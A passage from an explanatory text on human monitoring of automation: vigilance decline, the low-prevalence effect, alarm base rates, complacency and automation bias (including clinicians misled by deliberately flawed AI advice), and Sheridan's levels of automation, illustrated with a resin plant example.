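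In 1979, Raja Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile these results. His listeners heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, and each sound contained all the information they needed. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, so they had to compare each sound with one they remembered. Hits and false alarms fell over time in every condition, as they would if listeners had adopted a stricter criterion. Sensitivity fell only when listeners had to compare from memory at the faster rate.

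In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 42 studies covering 138 conditions and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many modern tasks are so easy that observers raise almost no false alarms. Someone whose false alarm rate is already near zero cannot lower it much by becoming stricter, so only the hits fall, and the calculated sensitivity falls with them. They had people watch for words naming four-legged animals and, for some participants, mixed in words for other animals as lures. When they compared only the targets with these lures, they found that the criterion became stricter but sensitivity did not fall. Similarly, Luna and colleagues found in 2021 that sensitivity declined only among participants whose false alarm rate started near zero.

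In 2021, McCarley and Yamani also varied the strength of the signals and found evidence for all three changes. Another group applied the same method to Luna's data and no longer found a loss of sensitivity, but found lapses in responding instead. Klein and Feltmate conclude that an apparent loss of sensitivity can be an artefact of very few false alarms, or of periods when people lapse or guess. They also think that rejecting the loss of sensitivity in every setting is unwarranted, and want researchers to repeat the older comparisons with better methods.

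The newest evidence favours a shift in criterion over a loss of sensitivity. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) showed people a stream of images, nine in ten of them for 1.64 seconds and the rest for 2.04 seconds. Participants had to judge every image "short" or "long", so the researchers could count missing answers. The criterion rose steadily, d′ did not change significantly, and missing answers became more common but did not drive the shift. However, counting missing answers does not detect people whose minds have wandered but who keep pressing "short" out of habit, since it is nearly always right. That habit lowers both hits and false alarms, as a higher criterion would.

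A designer can reasonably assume that supervisors become more reluctant to report faults as a watch goes on, and that their attention fluctuates. Their ability to tell a fault from a normal item is most likely to decline when items arrive quickly and they have to compare each one with a remembered standard.

The reluctance may be partly sensible. Craig argued in 1978, from 30 published studies, that observers begin by expecting too many signals and then adjust their reports to match the actual number. The typical experiment encourages this because signals are much more frequent in practice sessions than in the test. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people trained with frequent signals later did better than those trained with rare ones, even when signals were rare in the test.

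### Rival explanations of the cause

Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, say that no single theory yet explains the decline in vigilance across different settings. Three views of the decline matter most to someone designing a monitoring job.

In 2008 Joel Warm, Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that watching is hard mental work and stressful. In their view, people have limited resources for processing information. Every item calls for a decision and the watch allows no time to recover, so the resources run down and detection falls. If they are right, designers should lighten the work by slowing the flow of items, making faults easier to notice and giving people rest.

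The older view is that watching demands too little, so the observer's arousal gradually falls. In the 1990s, Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and colleagues developed a version that concerns attention more than sleepiness. They argued that when a task is repetitive and signals are far apart, the system that directs attention weakens and the person carries on by routine, without thinking. They found that people who describe themselves as absent-minded did worse at a task that required a key press for every ordinary item and none for the rare one. On this view, designers should add variety and give the supervisor more to do.

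Grier, Warm and colleagues tested these views against each other in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003). They asked 64 students to act as factory inspectors for 50 minutes. The students saw 20 pictures a minute, each for a fifth of a second. Each picture showed a part as a large dot between two small ones. A part was damaged if one small dot sat 1.5 cm from the large one instead of 1 cm, and one part in 20 was damaged. Half the students pressed a key for damaged parts. The other half pressed it for good parts, which should encourage thoughtless routine. If the students had withdrawn their effort, they should have found the work easy.

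In one experiment, two groups of students watched a screen, and detection fell in both. They rated the workload near the top of the scale, far above the rating that other students gave to sorting cards, and they reported more distress and worry and less engagement than the card sorters. This is good evidence that watching is not restful. It is weaker evidence that a mental resource ran out, because the experiment did not measure any such resource separately, and people struggling to keep their minds on a dull screen would also call the work hard and stressful.

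Peter Hancock's *In Search of Vigilance* (2013) describes the decline in vigilance as an appropriate adjustment to poor conditions that someone else has imposed, rather than a failure of the observer. He calls the decline iatrogenic, a medical word for an illness caused by treatment, and wants designers to remove the need for enforced watching. His later *On the Nature of Vigilance* is milder, and treats the decline as a sign of imposed conditions as much as of limited capacity.

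His argument is useful because it places responsibility on designers, who can change a post far more easily than they can change human attention. His explanation of the cause is harder to test, since every experiment imposes the watching. The decline is also not limited to bored employees. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which jumping spiders watched for about 12 minutes and their detection rate fell from 57% of targets to 40%, while the rate for humans fell from about 80% to 70%.

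All of these views support giving breaks. They differ on whether to give the supervisor a second task, which should hurt if resources are running out and help if the person has too little to do. The evidence is mixed. Mackworth's observers did worse while waiting for the telephone. In a 1963 experiment by Jerison, detection began to fall almost immediately when observers watched three displays at once. Yet Adams and colleagues found little or no decline when people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours. Those observers missed many signals throughout, however, and a lack of decline may just mean that performance was poor from the start. Loeb and colleagues found that extra mental demand helped only up to a fairly low level, beyond which the decline returned.

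### Forty minutes in an automated car

Most of these tasks involve dots, tones and clock hands. In 2018 Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton studied a task closer to what many people now do when they drive. Some partially automated cars steer and control their own speed while the driver watches for hazards the car cannot handle. Greenlee and colleagues put people in a simulator of such a car for 40 minutes and asked them to watch the road and report hazards.

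Detection dropped steeply over the 40-minute drive, which is short for a motorway journey, and drivers took longer to respond to the hazards they did notice. They also rated the monitoring as demanding and distressing and found it hard to stay engaged, much like Grier's inspectors.

A manufacturer couldn't apply the experiment's figures to real driving. Drivers are probably less careful in a simulator because nobody can be hurt, and a 40-minute test must include many more hazards than a normal drive for researchers to measure a detection rate. On a real road, a driver may watch for weeks before the car fails, and the rarity of failures itself makes monitoring harder.

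### Faults that are rare from the start

In a 2005 experiment published in *Nature*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures, similar to baggage X-rays, for a tool among overlapping objects. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, although the tools were no harder to see.

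People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In follow-up experiments, Wolfe's group traced it mainly to the criterion, meaning how much evidence people need before they report a target. People who expect to find nothing need more evidence, and they tend to stop searching sooner. Several attempts to persuade or push observers into a better criterion failed. A short burst of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked, and observers then kept a better criterion through a period of rare targets without feedback.

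Fleck and Mitroff suggested a simpler cause in 2007. Someone who has answered "nothing there" 50 times in a row may press the same key again before realising they have seen something. When observers could correct their last answer, the extra misses mostly disappeared. Wolfe's group later found that corrections didn't solve the problem in harder, more realistic searches, so an undo button, though easy to add, is only a partial solution.

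The effect also occurs among professionals at work. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. These six knew they were being tested, which may explain some of the difference.

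The low-prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement both lead people to miss faults, often because they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them. The decrement grows with time on watch, and a rest removes it. The low-prevalence effect depends on how often faults occur, so it affects rested supervisors too, and short shifts won't prevent it. It also occurs when people can study each item for as long as they like, whereas in most vigilance experiments the signal appears only briefly. If Craig is right, the two effects overlap, because part of the decline during a watch comes from the observer learning how rare the signals are.

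### Alarms and the base rate

The usual remedy for poor human monitoring is an alarm, which doesn't tire, but the rarity of faults limits how useful its alerts can be. Suppose a plant's instruments record 100,000 events in a month, of which 10 are faults, and an alarm catches 90% of the faults but also goes off for 1% of normal events. Operators would get about 1,000 false alarms that month and 9 real ones.

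true alarms: 10 × 90% = 9

false alarms: 99,990 × 1% ≈ 1,000

The operator hears about 1,009 alarms a month and only 9 are real, though a supplier could truthfully advertise the alarm as 99% accurate. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, the operator spends about 34 hours a month checking them, or nearly four hours for each real fault.

Raising the alarm's threshold helps with the workload and costs faults. The alarm's performance corresponds to a d′ of about 3.6, and the same bell-curve model gives these results for three settings:

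| False alarm rate | False alarms in a month | Faults caught, of 10 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 7 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 4 to 5 | 31% |

Even the strictest alarm in the table is false more than two-thirds of the time it sounds, and it misses more than half the faults. Only better evidence can reduce both kinds of error at once. If a second instrument checks every alarm, passing on 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones, the operator hears about 58 alarms a month, of which 8 are real. This works only if the two instruments make mistakes for different reasons. Two sensors on the same corroded pipe, for example, may fail together.

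People learn from experience how seriously to take an alarm. Wickens and Colcombe distinguish compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is trusting that all is well when it is silent, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007). False alarms reduce compliance (the "cry wolf" effect), and missed faults reduce reliance. Too much reliance is complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants.

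The loss of compliance is understandable. When an operator's last hundred alarms were false, finishing another job first usually does no harm, and a real alarm looks the same as a false one. The delay becomes a habit, and in a process that allows only 8 seconds to respond, a short delay is as bad as no response.

Wickens and Colcombe found reasons to prefer false alarms to misses. In their experiments, student pilots kept a cursor on target with a joystick while a display warned them of aircraft that would come too close. Two of the alerts made 20 errors each, one with 10 misses and 10 false alarms and the other with 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The pilots complied less with the second alert, but they detected conflicts more accurately and steered better, presumably because they could trust it when it was silent and keep their eyes on the main task. A three-level alert that added a "maybe"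 level brought no general benefit over a plain warning.

But about half the aircraft in these experiments were on a conflicting course, so 42 of the 58 warnings from the alert with more false alarms were real, a far higher share than 9 in 1,009. The result supports setting an alarm to err on the side of sounding when most of its warnings will still be true, but not in a plant where nearly all of them are false. Wickens and Colcombe mention earlier work by Sorkin and Woods, who showed that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low.

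### Setting the watch

Continuous watching for a brief signal calls for turns of about 15 to 20 minutes, with 30 as an upper limit. The usual figure of half an hour comes from the length of Mackworth's first measurement period, and most of the decline in detection has happened by then. Two people can alternate, but each change takes time because the newcomer has to learn the state of the process. If a proper handover takes both of them two minutes, handovers take up eight minutes of every hour with 15-minute turns and four with 30-minute turns. Longer turns may be better where the state of the process takes a long time to learn.

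Short pauses may provide some of the benefit of a full break. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, observers' detection and speed declined much less when they stopped for 30 seconds every five minutes than when they watched without a pause. Somebody or something has to keep watch during each pause, since a fault can occur then. A plant with several supervisors can stagger their pauses.

Supervisors can get feedback only if someone finds out whether there was a fault. When the laboratory tests every batch the next day, the supervisor can learn each morning which faults got through. When faults are very rare or nobody finds out about them, there is no feedback to give unless the plant deliberately places known errors in the work (inserted faults). Wolfe's results suggest that a few minutes of practice on real past faults, with answers, before the shift would also help and take less effort. Feedback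 should cover both misses and false alarms, because supervisors who hear only about their false alarms will learn to report less.

The choice of what reaches the supervisor probably matters more than any of these. Detection improves when a signal is stronger, stays visible for longer (up to about four seconds), appears in an expected place at regular times, or comes as both a sound and a light. It worsens as more items go past. If software in the resin plant cleared the 800 most obviously sound records out of 1,000, the supervisor would have 200 to read. Perhaps 19 of the 20 faults would still be among them, so nearly one record in ten would be faulty instead of one in 50. The supervisor would have no chance to see the fault that the software cleared, so the plant should have someone read a sample of the cleared records to measure how many faults are missed this way.

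The plant also has to decide how sure supervisors should be before they report a possible fault, and tell them. Otherwise they will set their own threshold, based on how rarely they find anything and how much false alarms annoy people. A rule such as "send the batch to the laboratory if you think the odds that it is faulty are at least one to ten" gives them a specific threshold. Among the most doubtful batches, the plant will then pay for about ten unnecessary tests for each fault, so whoever writes the rule should agree it with the laboratory first.

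## Getting people to check a machine that is usually right

A rule about when to send a batch to the laboratory has no effect if the supervisor never opens the batch's record. In most vigilance experiments, people had to find every signal themselves, but a supervisor usually reviews work that a machine has already checked, and tends to check less as the machine improves. Researchers have studied this problem as complacency, where people check too little, and as automation bias, where they accept the machine's output without verifying it.

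### Three tasks at once

The classic experiment on complacency is in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They kept the aircraft on course by hand, managed its fuel and were responsible for a set of gauges. Software watched the gauges and dealt with most malfunctions, and participants were supposed to notice and respond to any it missed.

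Some participants used software that detected a constant share of malfunctions, either about 88% or a little over half. For others, the software switched between the two levels every ten minutes. People with constant software caught 33% of the malfunctions it missed, and people with variable software caught 82%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

When the researchers removed the steering and fuel tasks, leaving only the gauges to watch, people caught nearly all the software's failures, however reliable it was, so the gauges were easy enough to read. With all three tasks, people had stopped looking at the gauges because the steering always needed attention and the gauges seldom seemed to.

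Plants can get some of the operator alertness that an erratic controller would produce without making their controllers erratic. One way is to hand the task back to the person for a while, which improved monitoring in Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*.

The software in the 1993 experiment failed far more often than any system a plant would buy. In 1996 Robert Molloy and Parasuraman ran half-hour sessions with a single failure. Only about half the people doing several tasks noticed it, and they were less likely to notice it if it came near the end of the session than near the beginning.

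Professional experience helps somewhat. Singh and colleagues found in 1998 that pilots with about 440 hours of flying caught more of the software's failures than non-pilots, but both groups showed complacency. In a 2001 study by Galster and Parasuraman, pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions with a cockpit system that reports engine trouble than without it. In 2005 Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the aid missed a conflict late in the session, considerably fewer controllers spotted it than when they worked without the aid.

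Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in their review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it. A test of a supervisor who has nothing else to do will therefore probably overstate how well the same person performs on an ordinary shift.

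### Omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's advice without checking it, or even though other evidence contradicts it.

Linda Skitka, a psychologist who studied both errors for NASA, compared how often people made them with and without an automated aid. In her report *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, 80 students steered a simulated aircraft while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight sessions they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always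 right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

They still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7. The averages show where the difference comes from:

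11.2 more correct where the aid was right − 2.3 more missed where it was silent − 3.9 more wrong where it misled = 5.0

By this count the aid is worth having, but the 11.2 are ordinary events and the other 6.2 are events the aid could not handle. If a mistake on one of those does nearly twice as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary event, the aid has no net benefit. In a real plant, the states the controller cannot handle are often the unusual and dangerous ones, so average accuracy may not be the right measure of an aid.

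The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who thought it failed more often made somewhat fewer errors, and those who felt it relieved them of responsibility made more. These correlations come from only 39 people and are suggestive at best, but they fit poorly with the idea that accurate information about a machine's reliability is enough to make people check it the right amount.

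Airline pilots made the same mistakes. In a simulator study published by Kathleen Mosier, Skitka and colleagues in 1998, pilots received a false engine-fire alert while their other engine instruments looked normal, and all of them shut the engine down. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only reduce an engine to idle on such an alert. Supervisors' own predictions are therefore a poor guide to how they will respond to a doubtful alert.

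Wrong advice seems to do more damage than missing advice. In another process-control simulation, people used an aid that worked perfectly several times and then either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. Accuracy fell in both cases, but much further when the diagnosis was wrong. People whose aid disappears at least know that they have to make the diagnosis themselves.

### Looking without seeing

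Getting supervisors to open the right screens may not be enough. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested a closely related question in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They trained 56 engineering students to look after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. Some worked by hand, and the others had an aid that diagnosed each fault. One version of the aid only gave the diagnosis, another also listed the actions to take, and a third carried out those actions once the student agreed.

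The students could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings. Each reading stayed hidden until a student clicked on it, then showed for ten seconds, so the researchers knew which ones each student had opened. On average, the students opened more than 90% of the readings they needed. Yet when the aid first gave a wrong diagnosis, up to half of the students accepted it.

Of the 18 students who missed the aid's mistake, seven had not finished checking. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the mistake spent much longer than usual on those readings, while those who missed it took no longer than they did when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking straight at.

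Researchers stopped a later simulation just after the student's decision and asked what the readings had been. They concluded that people can follow bad advice because they don't check fully, check without taking in what they see, or see the contradiction and believe the machine anyway.

A log showing that the supervisor opened the temperature curve is weak evidence that they checked it. Making the supervisor copy down the temperature may not add much, since Bainbridge noted that operators can write numbers without noticing what they are. It is probably better to ask a question that the supervisor can answer only by thinking about the reading, such as whether the valve is further open than it was an hour ago.

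### Doctors and wrong advice

Medical evidence since 2023 shows the same pattern among professionals who read images or cases. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 45%.

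Experience helped here, but even the best group lost almost half its accuracy. The drop probably overstates the danger in a clinic, because the researchers chose the errors and no real patients were at risk. However, wrong suggestions were common in this test, and the evidence in the last section suggests that rarer ones would be harder to catch.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians in the United States written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Unaided, the clinicians got 73% of diagnoses right. Advice from a sound AI model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and advice from deliberately biased models lowered it by about 11. One of the biased models tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

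Language models raise the same problem with written advice. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who saw advice with planted errors in three of six cases scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who saw advice without the errors scored 85%. Twenty hours of training was therefore not enough, though we can't tell from this experiment whether it helped, because there was no untrained group. Programmers who review code written by an AI agent are in much the same position.

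### When skipping a check makes sense

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to the way researchers used these results. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be poor system design. A supervisor with many things to watch should look only occasionally at something that rarely goes wrong, and will miss some faults even on the best possible schedule. A missed fault therefore doesn't show complacency. To show it, a researcher would have to work out how often the person should have looked and find that they looked less often.

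In the simplest case the sum is short. Checking an item pays when

probability of a fault × loss from a missed fault × chance of catching it > cost of the check

Suppose that a faulty batch of resin that leaves the plant costs 500 minutes of rework. Reading the batch's record takes one minute and catches 60% of faults. If 1% of batches are faulty, each check saves

0.01 × 500 × 0.6 = 3 minutes

on average, for one minute of work. If the controller improves until only 2 batches in 1,000 are faulty, each check saves

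0.002 × 500 × 0.6 = 0.6 minutes

and costs more than it saves. The break-even point is one faulty batch in 300. False alarms move it. If the supervisor wrongly sends one sound batch in 20 to the laboratory and each test wastes ten minutes, a check really costs a minute and a half, and it pays only when more than one batch in 200 is faulty.

A supervisor who knew that the fault rate was 0.2% would be right to stop reading every record, but it takes many records to establish that the rate is so low. Suppose the true rate is 1%, which is high enough to make checking well worthwhile. Because a reading catches only 60% of faults, the supervisor will still find nothing in 100 records more than half the time. They would have to read about 1,500 records in a row without finding a fault to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 300. Someone who stops checking after two weeks without finding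 a fault usually has far too little evidence to justify it.

The evidence also goes out of date. A new supplier or a software update can change the fault rate, and nobody will find out if nobody reads any records. A random sample is therefore worth reading even when the calculation shows that checking everything isn't worthwhile. Inserting faults can show what share of them the supervisor catches, which is the other number needed for the calculation.

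People seem less likely to make a check when it takes longer. Students using Manzey and colleagues' aids opened nearly all the readings for simple faults. For the most complex faults, they also had to try out control actions and see what happened. This took longer, and they often skipped it. Students whose aid did the repair work for them skipped it most often.

### When someone else bears the loss

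The supervisor spends the minute, but the customer or another department loses the 500. The calculation so far has counted both as if they fell on one person. Suppose a missed fault leads to only 25 minutes of awkward questions for the supervisor.

| Faulty batches | Saved per one-minute check, counting the whole loss | Saved per one-minute check, counting only the supervisor's share |
|---|---|---|
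| 10% | 30 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 1% | 3 minutes | 0.15 minutes |
| 0.2% | 0.6 minutes | 0.03 minutes |

Checking benefits the supervisor only when more than one batch in 15 is faulty, but it benefits the plant once the rate reaches one in 300. Between those rates, a supervisor who skips the check is acting in their own interest, and the plant loses money. Conscientious people check anyway, but a designer shouldn't depend on everyone being conscientious on every shift.

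The plant can raise the supervisor's share of the loss from a missed fault, or it can make checking less of a burden. It could count checking as part of the job and schedule time for it, so that checking doesn't take time away from the targets people are paid to meet. It could also redesign the record to make it faster to check. If reading the record takes ten seconds, then at a 1% fault rate each check saves the supervisor nine seconds on average, so the supervisor nearly breaks even without any change to the incentives.

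The same gap makes laboratory results harder to interpret. A student who misses a simulated engine fault loses nothing, so a lazy check may be reasonable for them. Experiments with professionals only partly solve this problem, because missing a fault in a simulator can't cause a real crash.

### Replies to the objection

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson tried to work out how often people should have looked. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a multi-task flight simulation and finds the one with the lowest. In their model, the best schedule was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied it to earlier results, people with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time. Complacency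 that built up with experience should have made them less efficient, so Bagheri and Jamieson doubted that it explained the poor detection.

This is a real but limited difficulty for the 1993 interpretation, because the model's answer depends on the costs the modellers chose. The model casts doubt only on the explanation for the missed failures, which did happen.

The best reply comes from studying where people look. In Metzger and Parasuraman's study, the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less than those who found it, which at least links the misses to reduced attention. It is also hard to argue that Skitka's students were sensibly saving effort, because they believed that nearly one instruction in five was wrong, knew that the gauges were never wrong, and could check them at a glance.

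Manzey and colleagues' 11 students are the hardest case to explain with the rational account, because they opened every reading and still gained nothing from the check. They may well have saved the effort of thinking, the part of a check that nobody else can see, but that saving would not make sense for anyone who cared about the answer.

Both sides can be right about different supervisors. Some check rarely because that is sensible, while others check less than they should or look without attending to what they see. An organisation can tell them apart only if it works out how much checking is justified before it measures how much people do.

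### Complacency as a label

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a more basic complaint in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). They used complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that passes for a scientific explanation. They argued that a folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a problem into measurable parts, that no observation could prove it false, and that people stretch it to situations it was never meant to cover.

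Blaming a missed fault on the operator's complacency is circular if the only evidence of complacency is the missed fault. According to Aerossurance, when British rail investigators reviewed accidents and near misses involving track workers since 2005, they recorded "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of them. In one near miss in 2015, a team had walked back along the line that morning with trains running and come to no harm, so they did it again after lunch. They all agreed that they had been complacent, but the word adds little to this account of what happened.

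Gemma Innes-Jones, a human factors specialist whose work Aerossurance describes, suggests asking whether people missed the risk or saw it and accepted it. The distinction is useful because a team that missed the risk needs information, while a team that accepted it needs a safer route or a reason to take longer.

Defenders of the concept of complacency can answer that researchers have since learned to measure it. In the Berlin experiments, complacency is the share of the necessary readings that a person leaves unopened before accepting a diagnosis. That share can be zero, so an observation can disprove the claim that someone was complacent, and the measure does not depend on whether the person then makes a mistake. This seems to answer the charge of circularity, and it looks much like what Dekker and Hollnagel asked for, which was to study how people perform and say less about their states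 of mind.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces the decline in monitoring with a simple learning network that has no attitude to the machine. This makes a complacent state of mind look even less necessary to explain the decline.

In a wider argument about situation awareness, workload and trust, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that these concepts help predict performance and have many experiments behind them. In *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* (2014), Joost de Winter proposed a compromise in which researchers treat each concept as whatever their procedure measures, without assuming that it names something in the operator's head. Dekker was not satisfied, because investigators and courts still accuse people of "losing situation awareness", whatever researchers mean by it.

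Dekker worries about the word "complacency" more in accident reports than in laboratory research, and he seems to be right about the reports. An investigator who records how often the operator looked, how often it would have been worth looking and what else the operator had to do doesn't need the word, and the word can't replace those facts if they are missing.

### What reduces over-reliance

More practice with a reliable machine teaches people that it is reliable. Instruction has mixed results. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs on a similar simulation. Some were told they could verify the aid's instructions, some were told they must, and some were told what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half also saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction.

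The on-screen prompt had no effect, and ordering people to verify did not significantly reduce errors. Explaining the errors to people reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but did not reduce omissions. This is relevant to the EU AI Act, which calls for supervisors to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness helps people question advice the machine gives, but it helps much less when the machine gives none, because nothing prompts them to remember what they learned.

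Adding a second crew member made no difference, although the pairs shared responsibility for monitoring. The partner also had arithmetic to do, and both watched the same screen with the same aid. Two people checking separately, without knowing each other's findings, might do better, but Skitka did not test that.

Specific information seems to work better than general warnings. Bagheri and Jamieson found that people caught more failures when they knew which conditions made the automation less reliable. An operator who is told that the controller misreads thin resin in hot weather, rather than just that it is not always accurate, knows when to check it.

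**Experience of failures in training.** In a 2008 experiment by Bahner and Manzey's group in Berlin, 24 people used the life-support simulation. During training, some saw the machine make rare wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that it might. Those who had seen the errors checked later diagnoses significantly more thoroughly, though the training did not eliminate complacency.

What people learned from one kind of failure did not carry over to another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had another 24 people experience the aid failing to raise an alarm at all. They became better at noticing faults that the aid had missed, but no better at catching wrong diagnoses. Training therefore has to include each kind of failure that matters. Simulating only a dead controller does not prepare operators for one that presents wrong output as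 correct.

Manzey and colleagues found that failures change people's trust and checking more than a run of good performance does, so a few failures can have a large effect. The experiments lasted days, though, and a supervisor may work for years, so the effect of a single course at the start of the job may not last.

**Accountability.** Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This fits the checking sum, because accountability shifts some of the loss onto the person who decides whether to check. In the 1998 study, external accountability did not have the same effect on professional pilots, although those who already felt responsible for their interaction with the automation made fewer errors. The pilots may have had little room to improve, because they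 answer for their decisions every day.

If supervisors have no way to see a fault, holding them accountable for it will probably just make them raise many defensive false alarms.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked 199 people to make decisions about meals with advice from an AI system. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explaining the advice did. However, people least liked the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

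In a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Committing to an answer seems to make people defend it, so this method leads them to accept less wrong advice but also to reject more correct advice.

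An independent judgement also takes the most time, because the person does the whole task again. Suppose that in the resin plant it takes ten minutes and catches 75% of faults. It is then worth doing only if more than about 2.7% of batches are faulty, far above the one in 300 that justifies a quick reading. Most plants could justify it only for the few batches where a mistake would be very expensive.

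**Explanations.** Showing people a machine's reasons may not help them catch its errors. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Jabbour and colleagues added images showing which parts of a chest X-ray had influenced the model. With the biased models, some images highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the lungs. Clinicians' accuracy still fell by about 9 percentage points with the images and 11 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

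Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested when explanations reduce over-reliance on AI. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with an AI system's suggestions. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made it much easier to see whether the suggestion was right. They made little difference when checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze.

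A useful explanation makes the machine's diagnosis easier to check. The resin operator who reads "Valve 3 stuck open, confidence 94%" has a reason to agree. If the message is instead "Valve 3 received the command to close at 10:02, and the flow through it is still 40 litres a minute", the operator knows which gauge to look at and what it should show if the diagnosis is right.

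## Dividing the work and setting the workload

If the software only shows the operator which gauge to read, the operator still has to decide what to do about the valve. The software could also recommend closing a second valve, close it once the operator agrees, or close it and report afterwards. Each option gives the software more of the task than the one before. The choice affects how the plant runs normally and how well the operator copes when the software fails, and it largely determines how many reactors one person can look after.

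### Levels and stages of automation

Sheridan's ten-step scale rates the level of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does. It dates from 1978, when he and William Verplank were writing about remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Here is a simplified form of the later version that Hawley and colleagues reproduce.

| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, so the person does the whole task |
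| 2 | Lists the possible actions |
| 3 | Lists only a few of them |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person agrees |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects within a time limit |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if someone asks |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its programming calls for it |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person |

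The scale mainly describes who decides. It leaves out who collects the readings and who interprets them, which matters a good deal to a supervisor. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and gave each stage its own level of automation. A hospital system might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a drug and deliver it through a pump. Alternatively, a doctor could accept the automatic diagnosis but choose the treatment without help.

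Researchers combine the two ideas into a "degree of automation", which rises when a machine does more within a stage or takes on later stages. This can rank some designs but isn't a measurement, so there is no way to tell whether a design that automates all of the analysis and none of the deciding is more automated than one that automates a little of each.

Sheridan also distinguished sharing control, where person and machine handle different parts of the task at the same time, from trading it, where one replaces the other. A Patriot operator who switches the system from semi-automatic to automatic for a ballistic missile is trading control. Designers have to decide who handles which parts if control is shared, or when to transfer it and how to return it if it is traded.

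### One fault under two allocations

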